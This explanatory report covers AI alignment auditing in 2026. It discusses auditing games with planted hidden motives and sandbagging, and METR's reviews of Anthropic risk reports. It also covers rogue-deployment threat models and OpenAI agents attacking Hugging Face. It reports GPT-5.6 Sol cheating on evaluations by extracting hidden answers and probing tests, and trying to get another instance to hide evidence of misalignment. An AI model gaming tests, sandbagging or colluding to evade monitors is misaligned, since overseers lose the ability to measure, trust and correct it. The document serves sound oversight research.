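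Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce the right evidence without helping the agent find the fault, which they call a tool-to-agent gap. For a model that faked programming solutions, a sparse autoencoder identified features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw-text completion, the agent never used it. Other tools distracted it from better approaches. An agent with Petri's transcripts questioned the target about a third as often as one without them. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they did not have.

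People can have the same difficulty. In the sandbagging game, the blue team disregarded probes that pointed to the right model. So a developer's report of how well a tool performs on its own doesn't show how well an auditor would do with it.

In 2026 Anthropic tested its natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes activations in sentences, in another auditing game. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, including putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, agents with the tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without the model's training data. MindStudio's *Anthropic's NLA Auditor Experiment* puts the success rate at 12–15% with the tool and under 3% without it.

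That is a large improvement, but at least 85% of attempts still fail to find the motivation. Repetition might help, since ten independent attempts, each with a 12% chance of finding it, would have a 72% chance of at least one success. But somebody would still have to recognise the correct report among the ten, and the attempts are unlikely to be independent, because an agent that overlooks a fault once may do so for the same reason every time. In AuditBench, the agent using only chat found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but on one model it found a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs.

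### Black-box and white-box access compared

On AuditBench, black-box tools beat white-box ones. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by more than 3 points on the models with the stronger training against confession. This gives developers only weak grounds for keeping auditors away from their models' internals, because the auditor was a small model that used its tools badly, and a human specialist might get more from the same activations.

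The best tool also varied from fault to fault. On the model with the bias against AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8. An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised it to 14, and two of the black-box tools raised it to 15. No white-box tool helped the agent find another planted behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. But when the agent had the model write users' messages, the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent guessed the behaviour from those.

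In the sandbagging game, black-box methods misled the blue team, while the probes pointed to one of the sandbaggers and fine-tuning exposed it. The comparison is imperfect because the team had already spent 160 hours on the models when it was allowed to train them. Still, the difference from AuditBench makes sense. A model that flatters people or promotes itself does so in its ordinary answers, so enough varied prompts will eventually reveal it. A sandbagger is harder to detect this way because its wrong answers can look exactly like those of a model that doesn't know the right ones.

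Auditors negotiating access should therefore consider which faults they are looking for. Fine-tuning, which Charnock and colleagues include from AL2 upwards, matters most for finding hidden abilities. Even the successful black-box tools need more than a normal chat window, because the auditor must control the raw text the model receives.

### From planted faults to natural ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because auditors know there is probably something to find and because training on a narrow dataset can leave obvious traces. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Would this change your answer?* that a planted fault often appears in a model's activations as a concept that is absent from the prompt. If a model has been trained to keep a secret word, for instance, an auditor can look for active concepts that nobody has mentioned. A natural fault is usually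 caused by something in the prompt, so no active concept looks out of place.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the difference by collecting thousands of unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two of the function's parameters. The researchers gave an agent the original transcript and asked it to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle, all of which had helped auditors find planted faults.

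None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and three families of predicting agent, even after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to optimise how the agent used the tools. The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the behaviour and the feature that caused it, but hardly ever connected the two. For the natural language autoencoder, a model acting as judge found an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

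The result undermines the assumption that a tool which finds planted faults will also explain natural ones. The tools could still be useful in an audit, because predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from searching for a hidden aim, and most of the behaviours were unrelated to hidden aims. The agents could also only read activations, not steer them.

How researchers plant a fault in a model affects how often investigators find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train harmless faults, such as false beliefs about baking cakes, into small models. They adjusted the training so that versions with the same fault displayed it about equally often. Investigators using activation oracles identified the fault 41.1% of the time on average, but 10.8% of the time when the researchers had mixed it into the model's normal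 training, which is closer to how a natural fault would arise.

The strongest results in that study generally required comparing the model with an earlier version that did not have the fault. An auditor with several checkpoints can try a similar comparison on a real model, but a natural fault may develop gradually, leaving no version that is clearly free of it.

Planted faults could also be harder to find than accidental ones. Many of the researchers who plant them also train the model to hide them, which an honest developer would not do. Taylor and colleagues note that their game represents a malicious developer trying to fool its evaluators, and that a model that began sandbagging by accident might be easier to catch. Such a model might plan its deception in its chain of thought, where an auditor could read it. But it might also adapt to the auditor's methods, which would make it harder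 to catch.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that planting a fault can also damage the rest of the model. In one published set of planted models, chat quality had fallen to about 86% of the original's. Among 19 models based on Szablewski and colleagues' designs, those that had kept more of their general knowledge tended to show their faults more clearly through the logit lens, a simpler forerunner of the J-lens (correlation 0.76). A tool's poor score may therefore partly reflect a badly made test model.

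Because the biases run in both directions, no fixed correction can convert a detection rate for planted faults into one for natural faults. An auditor who reports such a rate should state how the researchers planted the faults, whether they trained the models to hide them, and how many clean models were included. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on faults planted by several different methods. A developer could go further by giving an outside auditor a mix of altered and clean copies of its newest model, without revealing which are which, and allowing only as many hours as the real audit would. Treutlein and colleagues' exercise comes closest to this, but the auditor worked for the developer.

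Even a good set of test models contains only the faults that somebody thought to plant. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) proposed making auditing a field that advances by improving measurable scores. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that great science comes from new concepts, which cannot be compared numerically with the old ones. His objection has force when auditors are looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet described, but less when a board wants to know whether a particular method catches a known kind of fault, because without a score the board would have only the auditor's word.

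Auditing agents sometimes find behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic's red-teaming agent found several behaviours described in the Claude 4 system card, including a "spiritual bliss" state that the model tended to drift into. These discoveries do not give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many other unplanted behaviours the agent missed.

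## Reviewing a developer's risk reports, practices and incidents

The audits described so far examine a model. Others examine the developer's argument that its models are safe enough, and the practices and records behind that argument. The auditor works much like a referee of a scientific paper, but can ask for evidence that the developer will never publish. METR published five such reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and could check much more in some than in others.

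### How an auditor reviews an argument

The auditor starts with the private version of the report, since the public one may omit important passages. For the first review in the series, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without its redactions. A reviewer with both can check whether the redactions change the impression the public gets.

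The reviewer next identifies the claims that the conclusion depends on. Anthropic argued in that pilot report that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Sabotage meant autonomous actions by the models that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It also argued that its assessment would hold for future models within a stated scope. This second claim needs its own support, because evidence about two finished models bears only indirectly on models not yet trained.

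The auditor then looks for evidence that the developer left out, and may add some. In reviewing Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) drew on outside research, early results from its own unreleased tests, and its estimate of the model's time horizon (the length of tasks the model can complete, measured by how long they take humans). Such evidence lets a reviewer dispute the developer's facts as well as its reasoning.

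Finally, the auditor gives a verdict on each major claim. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* grades claims separately on the adequacy of the information, the rigour of the analysis and recommendations for reducing the risk. Separate grades let an auditor report that a conclusion is right even though the argument for it is poor. METR also tries to mark every place where non-public evidence informed its view, so that readers know which judgements they cannot check.

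### The reviews from October 2025 to October 2026

The March 2026 review covered two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, one dated 11 February and one that METR received on 3 March. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the later version. According to a machine-written summary on the news site PulseAugur, METR judged the risk to be low but had two main disagreements. METR was concerned that the model's awareness of tests might weaken the alignment assessment, and that some misaligned behaviour might have gone undetected. Apollo had declined to formally assess the same model because of the first concern.

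In May, METR again reviewed an original report and an expected revision, this time on whether AI could automate research and development. METR recommended that people read its review of the original. When a reviewer comments only on a corrected version, the public learns less about how sound the developer's own work was, and so about how far to trust its next report.

METR criticized the design of the staff survey in that report and also objected that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, which matters more in a small survey than in a large one. METR found a gap in the overall argument as well. Anthropic had considered the danger from AI that fully automates research, but AI that greatly accelerates research without fully automating it could contribute to the same danger. METR asked for larger surveys with finer answer options, and for other evidence that would give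 earlier warning of progress.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. The lack of reports is weaker evidence than the tests, because a company that had automated a field might not disclose it. A board that read only METR's conclusion would have missed the more useful finding that Anthropic turned out to be right about this risk but had released the model on an inadequate argument.

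Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that section for METR in October, and they call their work relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, under terms agreed before the company announced its evaluator programme. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions when the company checked the text.

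A reviewer with only the report can judge whether the conclusion follows from the stated evidence, but has to take most of that evidence on trust. Another chapter of the August report shows why this matters. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. The Next Web reports that the classifiers did not run on Anthropic's contractors' chats, 133 million in total, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself. An outsider who read an accurate description of the safeguard in December 2025 would have had no reason to suspect that it was off for a whole group of users. Auditors therefore sometimes test a developer's safeguards directly, including the systems that monitor its internal agents, as METR (2026) did at Anthropic.

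### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's longest investigation at Anthropic examined acceleration short of full automation, a gap it had pointed out in May. METR published two documents on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster the company's models are improving. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) evaluates what Anthropic wrote about the subject in August.

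METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). They held about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of the records it saw. These include benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers, and histories of algorithmic efficiency and computing power. METR also saw headcounts, staff surveys, code output and spending on running AI agents.

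The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three recent unreleased models by the codenames Anthropic gave METR: Model 2 (finished training in July), Model 3 (August to September) and Model 4 (September to October). Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the models and worked from records and interviews. METR could inspect how Anthropic had tested them, but it did not reproduce the scores.

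METR also relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did analysis and commented on the work. METR believed that nobody at the company knew more about measuring this kind of acceleration. Such experts can save an auditor weeks of misunderstanding, but they can also influence which questions it asks, and an auditor short of time may not notice. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive. Midway through the review, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety work, before METR had reached any conclusion about that division.

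### The estimate and its uncertainty

METR based its main calculation on an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The research group Epoch AI designed the original, and Anthropic has its own version, called AECI. The acceleration is a ratio of two growth rates:

acceleration = (index points per year since October 2025) / (index points per year before then)

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as they were earlier, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

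The interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and takes the choice of models as given. METR also tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. These matter because the value an index should give to a rise from, say, 90% to 95% correct depends on how hard the remaining questions are. Under the alternatives, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's models are also close to the top score on more and more of the benchmarks, which makes it harder to avoid choosing between these assumptions.

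When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Underestimating the earlier growth rate would inflate the ratio, because that rate is the denominator. For example, if Anthropic's true growth rate before October 2025 was 20% higher than measured, the ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

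Several other figures circulated at the same time, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) | Growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025, relative to its earlier growth |
| 1.1–2.9 | The same ratio under other analytical choices |
| 1.4 | The ratio when METR included models from all developers |
| 1.7 | Anthropic's own estimate in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, without the newest unreleased models |
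| About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising | METR's overall judgement of the pace in October 2026, on well-specified tasks |
| 1.97 | METR's calculation from one leading indicator in Anthropic's private August report |
| About 12 | Anthropic staff's average estimate of their own productivity gain from the best internal model |

Press accounts conflate some of these. Mowshowitz presents the range from 1.3 to 3 as a confidence interval, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says the true figure could lie between those numbers. METR wrote only that it would not be surprised by a rate closer to either number. It attached no probability to the range, and values outside it remain possible. The Associated Press story in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* compares the current pace with the pace a year ago, whereas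 METR's baseline is the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. Most, but not all, of the METR team that worked on the project accepted the doubling.

METR based its judgement of "about 2" on both the index and internal evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the internal evidence, so outsiders have to trust METR on that part. Still, according to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes confirmation bias less likely. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

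It also matters whether the change is lasting, because a single unusually good model can make a short series of scores look like a steeper trend. Mowshowitz concedes that, with only the public models, someone could argue that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Scores from the newer internal models made a lasting change more plausible, and Infobae reports that they also explain why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card. An auditor without access to unreleased models would have had a much weaker case for any acceleration.

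### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic's researchers did not agree on a figure.

The interviews suggest how AI might have this effect. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR heard that AI was mostly assisting researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although there were early signs that it soon might.

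Staff also voted in informal polls on Slack, where they put their own productivity with the best internal model at about 12 times what it would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, it would not make the company 12 times faster, because AI does not speed up every step of research. If AI makes a share *s* of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall gain is:

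speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/12)

With half the work accelerated, the company moves only about 1.8 times as fast, because it still has to wait for training runs and decide what to try next. This is a rough guide, since the formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that nobody uses the time saved to run extra experiments. Still, a twelvefold gain for individual workers is compatible with a doubling of the company's pace.

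METR reported no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months. Mowshowitz combines this with the growth rate and suggests that, on a naive extrapolation, AI systems able to improve themselves without human help may be less than a year away. METR's evidence only weakly supports this extrapolation. Its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and it had no confidence in its final view of them. It also does not know how far gains on well-specified tasks carry over to open-ended research.

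### The verdict on the August report

In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two" and, as quoted by KSL, concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

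Anthropic's public sentence was defensible given its numbers, but it would have led readers to think the company was comfortably below a limit it had almost reached. Only a reviewer who has both versions can find this kind of fault, because finding it requires comparing them.

METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in her own name, concluded from her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's scaling policy that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

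The published numbers support little more than "plausible". Anthropic's factor of 2 compares its research with the same research done without AI, whereas METR's compares the present with the past. If the pace is now twice the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would still be working at 1.2 times its old pace without that help. AI would then multiply the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, which is below 2. But researchers presumably had some help from AI before October 2025 too, so a comparison with no AI at all would give a higher figure. Both inputs also describe October, not July, and the calculation leaves out evidence METR had from the private report.

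The finding of low risk applies only to the July models. Models 3 and 4 had finished training by the time METR published it. A board deciding in November what to do with those two models could learn from the review how Anthropic tends to argue, but would need a new assessment of their risk.

### The Frontier Risk Report

All five reviews concern one company's account of its own models. In late 2025, METR (2025) set out a plan to regularly assess each developer as a whole and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. The pilot ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and examined the risk from agents that the companies use internally.

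METR asked each company what its best internal models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. It also tested the models itself and used system cards and other published research. It then wrote the private reports, and wrote the public one after the companies had approved what it could disclose.

The public report addresses whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. METR sorted its evidence into means (the harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). A rogue deployment requires all three, so a developer can lower the risk by removing any one of them.

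METR concluded that agents at the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against efforts to stop them. It did not estimate how likely such a deployment was. It expected agents to be able to start much more robust ones within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

Any company could withdraw from the pilot without METR disclosing it, until the company approved the use of its non-public information. The public therefore cannot tell whether another developer took part and left. If one with poor safeguards had done so, the remaining companies would give too favourable a picture of the industry. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies. Each could see its own position in its private report, but a government with only the public text could not tell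 which developer most needed attention. METR writes that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

A risk report concerns what might happen, but after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators could work backwards from known damage through the agents' records to reconstruct the event. METR called the result a "brief independent investigation" of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration.

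The three researchers spent six days on site, or at most 18 person-days. METR's later assessment at Anthropic took nearly 140 person-days. The researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents with poorer judgement than their own.

Mistakes by an AI reader affect some findings much more than others. If the reader reports that a message reveals a plan to attack a particular server, a researcher can open the message and check, which makes the finding as reliable as if a person had made it. A count is less reliable, because a reader that overlooks 20% of such messages will produce a total that is 20% too low. A finding that something never happened, such as that no agent objected to the attack, is the least reliable because there is no message to check. If one agent had objected, the same reader would have a 20% chance of missing the objection. If three had objected, the chance of missing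 all three would be 0.8%, but only if the errors were independent. A reader that misunderstood the agents' shorthand could miss every objection written in it.

Claims about motive are even harder to verify. To confirm Amodei's claim that the agents sacrificed themselves for the group, for example, an investigator has to show that an agent expected its action to end its own run and acted for the others' benefit. This may require following one agent through a long series of messages. An AI reader that works on short extracts could easily attribute that motive to an agent based only on the tone of a few lines.

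Investigators can estimate how often the AI mislabels records by having a person label a random sample without seeing the AI's labels, then publishing how often the two agree. In a sample of 300 records, 15 disagreements would suggest an error rate of around 5%, assuming the person was right. The check takes a few days, a large part of a six-day visit. With so little time, the researchers were better placed to explain the attack they had been told about than to establish whether OpenAI's agents had done anything similar that nobody had noticed.

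## How much confidence an audit result justifies

An audit report describes what an auditor did and found over a few days or months. A board or regulator usually wants to know something broader, such as whether the model is likely to do serious harm over the next year. To judge that from the report, readers have to allow for what the audit could have missed and what has changed since.

### A fault found, no fault found, and no fault

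An auditor can firmly establish that a model has a fault. If a model deletes files it was told to keep, anyone with the same access can read the transcript and rerun the scenario. One clear case is enough to show that the fault exists, but not how much it matters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer's automated audits of whether models weaken controls over themselves. A judge model graded each attempt from 1 to 10, and the developer counted 7 or higher as a clear violation, attempted or completed. The developer warns that these results do not establish that a model could complete such an action against live controls, or would try to in real use.

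An auditor can also establish that its methods found no fault, but that result depends as much on the methods as on the model. It also covers only the questions the auditor asked. METR did not assess the alignment of Claude Opus 5.5, so the absence of alignment findings from METR is not a clean result.

No audit can establish that a model has no faults, since that is a claim about every situation the model might meet. The 3/*n* bound limits what testers can conclude even about situations like those they tried, and several theoretical papers from early 2026 show a more fundamental difficulty than sample size. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of Meta's Llama 3 built to follow one policy when its input showed signs of an evaluation and another otherwise. Standard black-box audits could not distinguish it from an aligned model.

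*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) quantifies a similar problem for a model that misbehaves only when a rare trigger is present. If each test has probability ε of including the trigger, an auditor who runs *m* tests will encounter it *m*ε times on average. When *m*ε is around one or less, no black-box method can reliably estimate the risk, even if the auditor chooses each test based on earlier answers. With 10,000 tests and a trigger that appears in one test per million, *m*ε is only 0.01. If someone has a probe of the model's internals that works on the fault in question, it can avoid this limit in theory, because the number of samples it needs depends on its accuracy and not on the trigger's rarity.

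These worst-case results prove that a model could pass every test and still be dangerous, but they don't prove that ordinary training produces such models. A clean audit can therefore still be good evidence, and the useful question is how much it should change a reader's estimate of the risk.

### From a clean audit to a probability

Bayes' rule gives the answer if the reader can supply three numbers: the probability *p* of a serious hidden fault before the audit (the prior), the probability *d* that the audit detects such a fault, and the probability *f* that it raises a false alarm on a sound model. After a clean audit:

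P(fault | clean) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose the prior probability that a model has a serious fault is 10%, and the audit has a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Of 1,000 such models, 100 have the fault, and the audit misses 40 of them. It also clears 855 of the 900 sound models, so 40 of the 895 that pass are faulty. A clean audit therefore lowers the probability of a serious fault from 10% to about 4.5%.

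| Prior probability of a fault | After a clean audit, 30% detection | 60% detection | 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 7.6% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 24% | 15% | 4.3% |

The same audit would flag 60 faulty models and 45 sound ones, so an alarm raises the probability of a fault from 10% to about 57%. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, and it counts as a finding of fault only after someone has checked the transcript and ruled out the innocent explanations.

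Nobody knows an audit's true detection and false-alarm rates for a real model. The measured detection rates come from models with planted faults, and they vary so much with the tool and the fault that a careful reader would try several values. If the model reliably recognises tests and behaves well in them, the detection rate may fall as low as the false-alarm rate, and a clean result would not change the prior probability that the model has a fault.

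The reader's prior affects the conclusion at least as much as the audit does. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that a model is misaligned, then reads a clean audit that had a 60% chance of catching misalignment, ends up more worried than someone who starts at 10% and reads nothing. Auditors rely on priors too. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, it thought that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing significant misaligned reasoning of an "instinctual" kind that the evaluations would not make obvious. It considered this unlikely because of experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. That judgement was reasonable in 2025, but the grounds for it weaken as models become more capable and less like their predecessors.

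An audit result is harder to assess for readers who cannot see the evidence. Much of the material that Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders can give weight to METR's judgement, but they cannot tell how another competent auditor would have interpreted the same material.

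### Why a second audit may add little

If a second auditor also finds nothing, and misses faults independently of the first, the probability of a fault in the 10% example falls from 4.5% to 1.9%. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because a 60% detection rate could mean either that the method has a 60% chance of catching any fault or that it nearly always catches some kinds of fault and never catches others.

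Suppose two thirds of serious faults are of a kind that the method finds 90% of the time, and it cannot find the remaining third at all. Overall detection is still 60%. But the chance that two such audits both miss a fault is now

(2/3 × 0.1²) + (1/3 × 1) = 0.34

instead of 0.4² = 0.16. After two clean audits, the probability of a fault is still about 4%. The second audit has mostly rechecked the faults that the first would have caught anyway, and further repetition would never reach the invisible third.

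Two auditors can share blind spots without knowing it, for example if both use the same model to grade transcripts or both rely on records that the developer selected. A board that can fund a second audit would usually learn more from one that uses different methods. If the first team tested behaviour through an interface, the second might fine-tune the model or examine how it behaved during training.

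### The GPT-5.6 Sol measurement

Evidence that a model lacks dangerous abilities can also justify confidence in it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this an inability safety case. If a model cannot do serious damage even when a skilled hacker directs it, it probably cannot do so on its own, whatever its aims. The auditor then does not have to test for every form of misalignment, but does have to measure the model's abilities accurately, and a misaligned model would have a reason to underperform on the tests.

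In June, METR (2026) tried to measure how capable OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was. It concentrated on capability because it considered this a more important limit than alignment on the catastrophic risk from current models. Its measure was the 50% time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a logistic curve to the model's results. The curve can be written as:

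P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, *k* sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR therefore had to decide how to score these attempts:

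- Counting them as failures, METR's usual practice, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

METR considers none of these estimates a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, and no confidence interval accounts for the choice of scoring rule. Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. But finding a leaked answer is different from doing the work, so scoring the attempt as a success may overstate that ability. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the suite had few long tasks to begin with.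 The Decoder reports that only five of its 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it does not rest on the time horizon. The evaluation therefore provides strong evidence that Sol cheats, but much weaker evidence about its ability.

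METR updated its measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that one new task asked models to design evaluations, and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. An inability argument based on such a result applies to work that needs judgement, but not to coding or hacking, where software can check the answer and models are much stronger.

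Sol's cheating also affected METR's view of the alignment risk. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported fairly open misconduct, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to hide them. In Bayesian terms, a model that learns to evade detection lowers *d*, which makes the same clean result weaker evidence.

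METR had specific grounds for this suspicion, because in one kind of incident that OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR's reassurance is harder to accept in full, because catching clumsy misconduct is rather weak evidence about the chance of catching skilful misconduct. METR itself thinks that a conventional test before release cannot show whether models are just getting better at evading the monitors, and that finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

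### The four AI Assurance Levels

Most readers of an audit will never calculate a probability, so they need a simpler indication of how far they can rely on the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. An AAL takes into account the auditors' access, which is all that the access levels AL1 to AL3 cover, and also their methods, their independence and how much of the company they examine.

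| Level | What it requires | What it would justify saying | What could still escape the auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of a system; some internal information | In three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to bring out; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
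| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access; safety cases, incident records and samples of training logs; interviews across the company | We reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in systems the auditors did not sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models; authority to examine anything; continuous monitoring | We can see all major training runs, and none above the agreed size went undisclosed | Collusion between several parties; tampering with the monitoring systems or the hardware supply |
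| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by separate teams; tamper-evident logs; verification of the hardware; unannounced inspections | The company complied with agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown weaknesses in established cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought that with heavy early investment AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the higher levels.

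The higher levels are mainly meant to prevent what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, where an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the company from a correct finding about one part of it. For example, an auditor might clear a well-behaved public product without examining a riskier internal model, or test a chatbot that is safe by itself but dangerous inside an agent with many tools. The lower levels are also much better at catching honest mistakes than fraud, because the auditor takes more of the company's claims on trust.

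The 2026 engagements do not exactly match the levels of the scale. Apollo had three days with Astra, less than the few weeks expected at AAL-1. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and had the interviews and internal records expected at AAL-2, but it did not run the models, so it could not claim to have reproduced the company's tests.

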